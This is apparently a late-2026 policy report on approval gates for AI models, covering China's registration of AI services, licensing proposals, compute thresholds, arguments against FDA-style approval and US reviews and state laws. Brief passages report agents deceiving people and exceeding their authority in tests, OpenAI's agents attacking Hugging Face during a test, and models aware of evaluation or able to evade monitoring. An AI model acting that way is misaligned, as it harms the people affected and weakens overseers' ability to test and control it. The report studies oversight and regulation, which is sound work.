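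The method relies on tasks that people gave to older models, so it can miss new kinds of work that a more capable model will attract. Like a drug trial, it also misses rare failures. If a model did something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a sample of 54,218 tasks would have a 58% chance of containing no case. At a million tasks a day, the same model would cause about ten disasters daily. Records of actual use would fill some of these gaps, but they exist only after release begins, so they help a gate mainly when release is staged.

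When all of this fails, incident reports can reopen a decision. METR (2026) already gives staged tests of misbehavior little weight. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme action to gain lasting power. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations.

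Reports have already changed at least one official judgment. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. It released two stronger models anyway, giving the new estimate in the document that accompanied them. A regulator could give a reopened decision more effect by refusing to clear a developer's next model until the developer had explained the last one's behavior, as American regulators did with Volkswagen's 2016 diesels.

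Someone first has to notice the behavior. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, and outsiders can test AI models sold to the public, as peralice did within days of Fable 5.2's release. When only a company's staff can use a model, the public depends on the company, or on evaluators it has given access, to report what went wrong.

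## China's registration of AI services before public release

Lawmakers designed the gates for medicines, devices, aircraft and cars without AI in mind. China has had a mandatory gate for AI services since August 15, 2023, and its AI companies have competed fiercely throughout. Its experience is therefore the closest precedent for a Western AI gate.

### Who has to pass

The gate comes from the Interim Measures, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. According to AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they cover anyone who offers the mainland Chinese public a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including services that other companies' software reaches through an API, a programmed connection to the model. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization",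 which could describe almost any popular chatbot, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer can train a model of any size and use it for its own AI research without applying to anyone. China's release gate therefore doesn't restrict further training or internal deployment.

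A filing nominally informs the government, but in practice it works as an approval. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and at first admitted only a limited number of users. It opened the service fully in September, after the government approved its filing, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024).

A company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing at the national level. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) explains that algorithm filings center on a security self-assessment that the company writes on the CAC's templates. The public can see which services have passed but not the full technical details. A developer whose app merely calls a model that has already passed only has to register with the local office.

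If a company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the fault, regulators can suspend its service, but the Measures don't provide for halting its training. Regulators can also block foreign services that don't comply, so the gate covers both foreign and domestic rivals in the Chinese market.

### The test

Since November 2025, applicants have had to meet the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but providers must meet it to complete a filing, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents. The details below come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, except for the pass marks for refusals, which come from the February 2024 Chinese technical document on which the standard is based.

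| Part of the test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | None; reviewers sample the data | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content in each source |
| Questions that might produce prohibited content | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused |

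Eight of the 31 risks concern what the standard calls socialist core values and include inciting subversion, undermining national unity and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14.

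A model should answer some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything that touches on politics. Refusal may still help in doubtful cases. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) unofficially tested a range of models on 2,303 questions and found that the most compliant ones did well by refusing ambiguous or borderline questions.

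Companies build the question banks themselves and have to update them at least once a month. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. This is a sensible way to find and repair faults, but if a company used the same questions for its official assessment, the result would be weak evidence of how the model handles new ones. Regulators and outside evaluators can also test against the standard, which gives some protection against this problem if they write their own questions.

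A model can also meet an average pass mark while failing completely in one area. Suppose a company uses the minimum of 2,000 questions, 50 of which are about promoting terrorism. A model that fails all 50 and passes the rest still scores 97.5%. Such a pass mark may be tolerable when the harm is an offensive sentence, since one more makes little difference, but it would be a poor rule where a single failure could kill many people.

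The standard's drafting organizations include the AI companies Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities and government institutes, but not Moonshot or Z.ai. The government had already softened the Measures, turning the draft's training-data obligations into guidelines. Neither fact proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because companies have knowledge that a technical committee needs, and a government that wants a strong AI industry might have relaxed the rules without lobbying.

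### Severe risks

The list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, though some broader risks, such as endangering national security or a person's health, might cover instructions for making a weapon. The test examines a model's answers to questions, but doesn't measure how much the model could help a skilled attacker or what it would do as an agent with network access. A service could apparently pass without anyone checking for the dangers that worry Amodei.

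Chinese authorities have started to address these dangers in other documents. In 2025 they published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of recommendations. It said more about catastrophic risks and open-source models and called for a system of safety assessment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A third version followed in September 2026. That month, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun work on a safety benchmark for large models, addressing concerns that include data leaks and models' false statements. Standards officials are also drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents.

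Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's largest AI conference, found that regulators still focus mainly on information security and politically sensitive output. It also found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. If so, they will do little about risks that the official test leaves out.

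### Whether registration slowed developers

The number of services that have passed has grown quickly. The table combines official figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Some totals are calculated from the number of services added.

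| End of | Services with a national filing | Apps with a local registration |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 67 a month in September and October 2026, so it evidently has not hit a fixed limit on how many services it can process. But these numbers don't measure how long each service waited. The CAC could complete 67 filings a month even if every application took six months.

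The rules on algorithm filings give officials 30 working days to process a complete application. The CAC's notices include no application dates or refusal counts, so they don't show whether the agency meets that limit for generative AI, how often it sends applications back, or how many companies give up. Developers have said little in public about how long they waited, and they have good reason not to complain about a regulator whose approval they need.

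Release dates give indirect evidence of whether registration slows developers. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after its previous release in June. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) quotes Bloomberg describing this pace as "iterating fast". Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. American developers, who faced no such gate, also released new models every few months, so registration does not appear to have made the strongest Chinese developers release less often. Each model may still have reached the public some weeks late. The Chinese lag behind American models also reveals little about the gate, since Chinese developers have far fewer chips.

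The way updates are handled may explain why experienced companies lose so little time. The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026, although Chinese companies must have updated many models then. Some may have filed new versions as new services. But under the standard, companies need only have a procedure for repeating their in-house assessment after an important update, so many new versions probably never went back to the regulator. That saves time but allows the kind of gradual drift seen in hip implants.

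The gate is therefore likely to burden newcomers most. They can avoid the national filing by building an app on a model that has already passed, and many apparently do. During the first ten months of 2026, local registrations of these apps more than doubled, while national filings rose by two-thirds. The number of apps would probably have grown anyway, because building one is much cheaper than training a model. Still, the easier local registration brings the owners of approved models extra customers and gives small developers a reason not to compete with them.

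Foreign companies may have waited longest. Apple began offering its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024. It had completed the Chinese filing for tablets and laptops by November 2026, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). It is unclear how much of those two years the registration itself took, since a foreign company also has to deal with investment rules and political tension between China and the United States.

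### Weights that anyone can download

Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, but the gate applies to services. The Measures don't cover someone in another country who downloads the weights, and they exempt a Chinese company that runs the model only for its own staff. If that company builds a public service on the model, it has to pass the gate itself, so in China the check at least comes before most ordinary users see the model.

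The standard requires providers to screen what users type, employ people to monitor the service, and set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited material, but someone who runs a downloaded model can do without all of these measures. By August 2026, people around the world had downloaded Chinese open models more than ten billion times, according to the industry ministry's figures in 赵 and 周 (2026), *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间*.

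The government has so far accepted the open distribution of models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider openly distributing them an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China influence and customers abroad. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, but it argues that limits may now be necessary.

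China may add a gate for frontier models, a security review just before their weights become public. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see the government moving toward three levels of control. Companies could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would need the security review, and the most sensitive models would stay within China. Wagner and Lindblad, writing about new Chinese export controls on AI in October, did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

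### The promised AI law

China still has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted on November 4. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the government's main planning agency, said the country would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive one. The government would also set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI, according to the state news agency report *深化拓展“人工智能+”行动 推动海洋经济高质量发展* (魏 and 邹, 2026). It would support "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision, and encourage regulators to recognize one another's findings.

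These plans cover the five years to 2030, and Wang gave no date for the law. The State Council, China's cabinet, has had such a law in its legislative plan since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). On July 31, the planning agency's spokesman had already promised to speed up the legislation and said he wanted AI to develop both quickly and steadily, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported. The law is evidently not meant to slow AI development.

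The law could still extend the gate from release to development. Wang also said that safety should run through research and development as well as use, according to 姜 (2026), *佳话现场丨“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰*. If lawmakers took this literally, they could end the exemption for research and internal use. A developer might then need to pass an evaluation before it trained a larger model or used a new one to automate its own research.

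The phrase "whole life cycle" could also mean only that a new law would extend the existing standard's controls. Those already cover training data, model output and monitoring after launch, mostly to keep prohibited content out. Scholars have published competing drafts that leave the question open. A group at Nanjing University released one in April 2026, a short statement of principles that would leave the details to later rules, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Such a law could pass sooner than a detailed one, but it would settle little about internal deployment until regulators wrote those rules.

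## Proposals for a drug-style approval process for AI

China's gate mostly keeps prohibited content out of public chatbots. Since 2023, Western researchers have designed gates for more severe dangers, usually with drug or aircraft approval as the model.

### Licenses to deploy and licenses to develop

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early version of this proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought frontier models needed their own rules because a model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected or noticed, because developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and because models spread quickly to people who can get around the safeguards.

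"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) argued that self-regulation by companies was unlikely to be enough. A government would first need safety standards and a way to see what developers were doing, such as registration requirements and whistleblower protections. To enforce the standards, it could empower an authority to punish violations or go further by "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI".

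A deployment license comes after training and determines whether and how a company may release its model, while a company would need a development license before it could build the model. The group's use of "potentially" suggests it was less sure about development licenses, yet much of its argument favors them. The developer's staff are the first people exposed to any ability that nobody has noticed in a model, and a thief can steal the model before the developer applies for a deployment license.

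In Anderljung and colleagues' proposal, a company might release a model freely, release it with safeguards, or withhold it, depending on the risk. For frontier models, they also suggested a risk assessment before training and a rule against large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. This rule is a speed limit in Leicht's sense, because it could block even a perfectly safe model.

The group warned that licensing could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with AI. It also admitted that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

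### One model's path through the gates

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a much more detailed design, borrowed mainly from the FAA's certification of aircraft types. It points out that American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

The following example takes an imaginary model, Heron, through the steps that *Certified Safe* proposes. Heron's numbers and mishaps are also invented.

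Suppose the law covers any model whose training will take more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ to train a model called Heron. Heron would enter the approval process because of its planned compute alone, before anyone knows what it will be able to do.

The company then needs a Training Authorization. To get one, it describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts how Heron's capabilities will grow during training, and shows that it has taken the safety and security measures it agreed on with the regulator. Inspectors find that an outsider could break into the servers, so training starts a month late. Authorization is required before training partly because someone could steal a half-trained Heron and finish training it elsewhere.

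The regulator monitors the training, and the company periodically tests a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. Halfway through training, Heron already does as well on a hacking test as the company had forecast for the finished model. *Certified Safe* recommends checkpoint estimates because a bad forecast is a sign that the company understands its training run less well than it thought.

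During these months the two sides also write the Certification Basis. In this document the regulator lists the requirements Heron must meet before the company can legally deploy it, and the company plans experiments to show that Heron meets each one. After the surprise at the checkpoint, the regulator adds a requirement that Heron refuse to help attack power grids, even when skilled testers try to trick it.

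When training ends, the company runs the experiments and the regulator verifies them. Heron fails the new requirement, then passes after the company spends six weeks correcting the fault. The regulator issues a deployment card, which allows customers to use Heron through the company's own service but forbids publishing the weights. The card comes with instructions for continued safety, under which the company must watch for attempted attacks and report serious incidents.

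Heron reaches the public ten weeks late, but the repairs need not delay the company's next model, because other researchers can start on it meanwhile. The month's wait before training matters more for the pace of development, but a company could avoid it by applying for its next authorization while the current model is still in training. The design would therefore slow development substantially only if the regulator refused the next Training Authorization until Heron had passed, which would make it a development gate.

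The design has five main difficulties, by its own account:

- A company could deploy a model without permission, especially inside its own offices, where inspectors may not notice. Protecting whistleblowers would help, as would better ways to track computing power.
- Nobody has a list of requirements that is specific enough to test and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready. Letting the company take part in drawing up the certification documents adds a risk, as Boeing's description of MCAS showed.
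- Each requirement needs an experiment that reliably demonstrates it. Evaluation awareness has made this harder since 2024.
- A compute threshold may be a poor way to separate dangerous models from safe ones.
- The paperwork could slow American companies down for little benefit.

*Certified Safe* called for urgent work on evaluations, deployment conditions and the tracking of computing power, so that an approval process could work later. Evaluations, at least, still fall short, as METR's difficulty testing Claude Mythos 5 showed.

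### How AI differs from a drug

By 2024 many people had called for an "FDA for AI", but *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that these calls relied mostly on "vague metaphors". Daniel Carpenter, who had studied the FDA for two decades, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as the power to require tests combined with the power to use the results to forbid a company's next step. They examine the conditions a product must meet for this to work and find that drugs meet them much better than frontier AI does.

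Thousands of patients take the same drug molecule, so a regulator can pool their experiences and notice that too many of them have liver damage. An AI model changes whenever someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, so ten incident reports may concern ten different systems. Medical device regulators know the problem of updates well, but an approval process for AI would also have to settle who should apply. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may decide which safeguards the public gets, but it usually lacks the expertise and inside information to test the model properly.

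Drug regulators also have a fair idea of what can go wrong. They can measure damage to the liver or heart, estimate how often it will occur, and say what it will mean for the patient. With AI, people may be able to identify a danger but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Worse, there may be dangers nobody has thought of, and testers would not test for those. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

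They do not conclude that a regulator should forbid anything that could conceivably end in catastrophe. That rule would forbid almost any powerful technology. A regulator would also have to weigh the benefits and consider how people would respond to the danger.

Risks from AI can cross borders in a way that most risks from drugs cannot. If Britain approves a bad sleeping pill, Americans who don't take it are safe, so each country can set its own standard. But a dangerous model trained in a country without a gate could harm people everywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine. They find hope in the history of drug regulation. European countries long had weaker rules than the United States, but they moved toward the American standard rather than competition pushing the Americans to relax theirs. Many observers now consider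 Europe the stricter of the two.

The fourth difference is that an abandoned drug does little harm, whereas an abandoned model is still a working program that someone can steal or use. This raises the question of whether a company should need approval for a large training run, for major changes afterward, or even for operating the data center. In 2024 the argument for requiring approval before release was mainly about theft. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which an approval gate at release could not have stopped. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

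### When approval could work, and the tests it produces

Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this makes an approval process impossible. It becomes more practical if only a few large companies can afford to build frontier models, since a regulator can keep track of a few, and if large training runs need so much computing power that data center owners can detect them. Evaluators also need agreed measures of the worst risks, and other countries need similar minimum rules.

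Governments might introduce an approval process for AI in steps. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect drugs and remove bad ones from sale, and Congress added approval only in 1938. An AI regulator could likewise learn what to measure from registration and incident reports before it had the power to refuse approval.

The obvious problem is that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and disasters sped it up. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had tested for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not toxicity, killed more than 100 people and led to the 1938 law. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a government may not be able to recover from the worst AI disasters and learn from them. Their gradual approach therefore suits harms that start small and is weakest against the sudden catastrophe that most worries supporters of a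 gate.

They also describe a benefit of requiring approval. A company would often be willing to sell a product on less evidence than a regulator wants. A company that needs the regulator's approval runs experiments it would otherwise have skipped, and runs them the way the regulator prefers. Most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments rather than the final decision. Grabowski and colleagues found much the same when they measured the sources of delay in drug development.

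Requiring tests is probably the most useful thing a gate does in a race between AI developers. Every company has to devote staff and computing power to tests that a hurried rival would skip, and everyone learns more about what the models can do. A duty to publish test results does less, because a company can test less and so have less to publish.

The agency's veto also influences companies between applications. Drug makers earn most from their newest products, so they want a good reputation with the agency that will judge the next one. AI companies release new models every few months, so they should care even more about their reputation with a regulator. However, the same incentive did not stop Boeing from misleading the FAA.

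The regulator's influence over a company weakens sharply once it has granted approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies and had completed 26 of them five years later. This is another reason for an AI regulator to make its approvals expire.

### A filter based on training compute

A gate before training needs a filter that works before there is a model to test, and training compute is the natural choice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look. The developer's obligations should then depend on the results of evaluations.

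The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify models that need extra rules, and an American plan for export controls used 10²⁶. As companies buy more chips, a fixed threshold covers more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

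David Sacks objected to a bill drafted by Anthropic that set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In October 2026 he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on November 30 he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, and argued that the rule would burden small developers and favor rich ones.

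Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that cast doubt on that estimate and revealed the opposite weakness. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new standards of performance, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes. The total includes the later stages of training, and many of the models used "considerably less", according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

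A gate with a threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have let most of the year's Claude models pass without examination. But Vladimir Nesov, a participant in that discussion, notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have exceeded that threshold. The gate might then have caught the models that most needed examination, at least when they first appeared.

A fixed compute threshold would soon miss new models as capable as those it once caught. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model as capable as Heron, which needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, would drop below a threshold of 10²⁶ after about seven months and below 10²⁵ after about 23. A single threshold therefore can't meet both of a regulator's aims, because it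 has to fall over time to keep catching models as dangerous as Heron and rise to avoid burdening small developers with harmless models.

backslashN fears that the same trend undermines international agreements, many of which would rely on watching large clusters of chips. If a dangerous model needs less compute than expected, a secret project is easier to hide.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and act as an assistant.

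Kaplan showed how much that stage can add. Three Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough, but each comparison here is within one company. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

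Anthropic would prefer to look at a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. These are better guides to danger, but a regulator can't measure the first two until the model exists. The regulator could instead judge the developer by its last model. A company whose latest model had passed a certain level of capability would need authorization to train the next one, however little compute it planned to use. The compute threshold would still apply to newcomers. Such a rule could have covered Anthropic throughout 2026, but it would still miss a new company with an unusually efficient method.

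### The case against approval before release

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies that the public blames a drug regulator when an approved drug does harm, but rarely when people die waiting for one, so officials err on the side of delay. The essay's main example is beta blockers, heart drugs that reached Americans years after they reached Europeans. Experts think that delay led to thousands of deaths a year.

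The loss from delay could be larger for AI, because a late drug affects people with one disease, while a late model affects everyone who would have used it, including doctors reading scans, researchers looking for new medicines and engineers repairing security flaws. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". According to the essay, a general-purpose model has so many uses that probably no one could say what "safe" means or how long proving it would take.

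Much of this is persuasive, and the evidence on the drug lag supports part of it. But a person waiting for a new AI model can usually use the previous one in the meantime, while a patient waiting for a drug may have nothing. The cost of delay is therefore only the extra value the new model would have provided. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI is worth $400 billion a year to its users and each new generation adds 10%. Delaying one generation by three months would cost $10 billion, and doing this to three generations a year would cost $30 billion a year. A gate that prevented one $300 billion disaster every ten years would pay for itself. The most important estimate is the chance that a gate prevents a disaster, and nobody can make it with confidence.

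If every model waits equally long for approval, each stays on sale for as long as before, so models' short commercial life is less of a problem. A rival that did not have to pass the gate would still gain an advantage.

A regulator could approve a model without proving it safe for every use. Amodei's proposal names four dangers to test for, and *Certified Safe* would allow a model subject to conditions. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a narrow gate like this could miss unlisted dangers, but it could be quick enough to preserve most of the benefits.

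The essay also predicts that approval would favor large companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, over start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Experience with medical devices supports this. A threshold can exempt small developers for a while, though Sacks is right that a fixed one would not exempt them indefinitely.

Instead of a gate, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recommends voluntary testing, shared standards, a rapid response to specific threats and early access for cybersecurity defenders. All of these are useful, and a country can adopt them alongside a gate, just as drug companies face both approval and lawsuits. On their own, they do little to slow a race between developers, because a company that declines a voluntary test gets ahead of one that accepts it.

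The hardest objection to answer is about free speech. The essay argues that requiring approval for AI models looks like prior restraint because the models produce text and images. Prior restraint means requiring official permission before publication, which the US Constitution rarely allows. China's political tests for chatbots show that the danger is practical as well as legal. An American law could confine the regulator to physical and digital dangers, such as weapons and hacking, and forbid it to consider the opinions a model expresses. A gate on training or internal use would probably raise less of a speech problem, because it would not control the public's access to a model's answers.

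## The United States in 2026: model reviews, a voluntary accord and three bills

Free-speech law makes it hard to write an approval process for AI in the United States, and Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. By then, the government had set up voluntary reviews of new models, six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump, and members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

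### Voluntary reviews

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the administration's change of mind to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its unprecedented hacking abilities. For months before, officials had dismissed worries about AI and national security and mostly tried to override state safety laws.

The executive order that Trump signed a few days before June 4 only set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug approval had suggested that a mandatory gate might follow. A president can direct agencies by executive order, but generally needs Congress to pass a law to make a private company hold back its product. The next president can also revoke Trump's order.

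A voluntary review may still be hard to refuse, because AI companies want government contracts and favorable export rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, remark that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Officials therefore have a good deal of informal power, and without a standard set by law, they could use it for purposes unrelated to safety, as critics suspected had happened with the FDA's priority vouchers.

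For pacing, such a review is at most a release gate, so development can continue while officials examine the model.

Making the review mandatory would not necessarily make it stricter. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a proposed framework built around a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the strength of this gate would depend on CAISI's capacity.

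The institute counted roughly five frontier developers. If each released a model every four months and an evaluation took six weeks, CAISI would have 15 models a year to evaluate. Two teams could do that work in 45 weeks, but releases don't arrive evenly. If three companies submitted models in the same week, the third model would wait six weeks for a free team. With a 30-day deadline, its developer could release it before testing began.

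The framework also assumed that private assessors would do much of the work, though hardly any such industry exists. The institute thought that, with so few developers, government assessors might be both quicker to set up and more independent. The three bills now before Congress differ on whether assessors should be private or governmental.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the day after news that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that they accepted:

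- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and the company must also ensure that its models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
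- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

These layers reach further into development than China's registration does because they cover training, but none of them is a gate. If an auditor finds that a company's controls are defective, the company has promised to repair them but not to stop training or selling the model in the meantime.

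The accord also has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's approval is a little surprising because only weeks earlier he had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a cartel, but agreeing on safety practices threatens competition less than agreeing to slow down.

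The original accord had no deadlines. On December 3, after a meeting with the companies, the White House published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

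The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the companies have standards for them to check, and will have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor. Pollution auditors in Gujarat who were hired this way often reported illegal emissions as legal. The companies could reduce this problem by letting the government's task force assign the auditors, or at least by publishing the auditors' terms. METR, for example, published its right to disclose redactions.

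Even so, the accord may improve safety at companies that had not previously let outsiders examine their controls. Public dates also make it easier to notice when a company falls behind. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, although Amazon develops the best American open-weight model. A company that stays out, or signs and does little, gains a small advantage over one that spends heavily on the four layers, so the accord faces the same pressure as any other voluntary restraint in a race.

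### State laws, and attempts to override them

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the three requires official approval of a model.

California's SB 53 comes closest to a gate. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. The developer must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. But these rules only require transparency, so even an alarming report doesn't oblige the developer to delay a release.

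From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so compliance will depend more on developers' concern for their reputation than on the fine. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

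These state laws have influenced the federal debate because Congress can override, or preempt, them. Developers would rather follow one national rule than several state ones. Republicans who want preemption have therefore had a reason to support a federal safety bill, and safety advocates have had to judge whether the federal rules would justify losing the state ones.

### From private audits to a power to block

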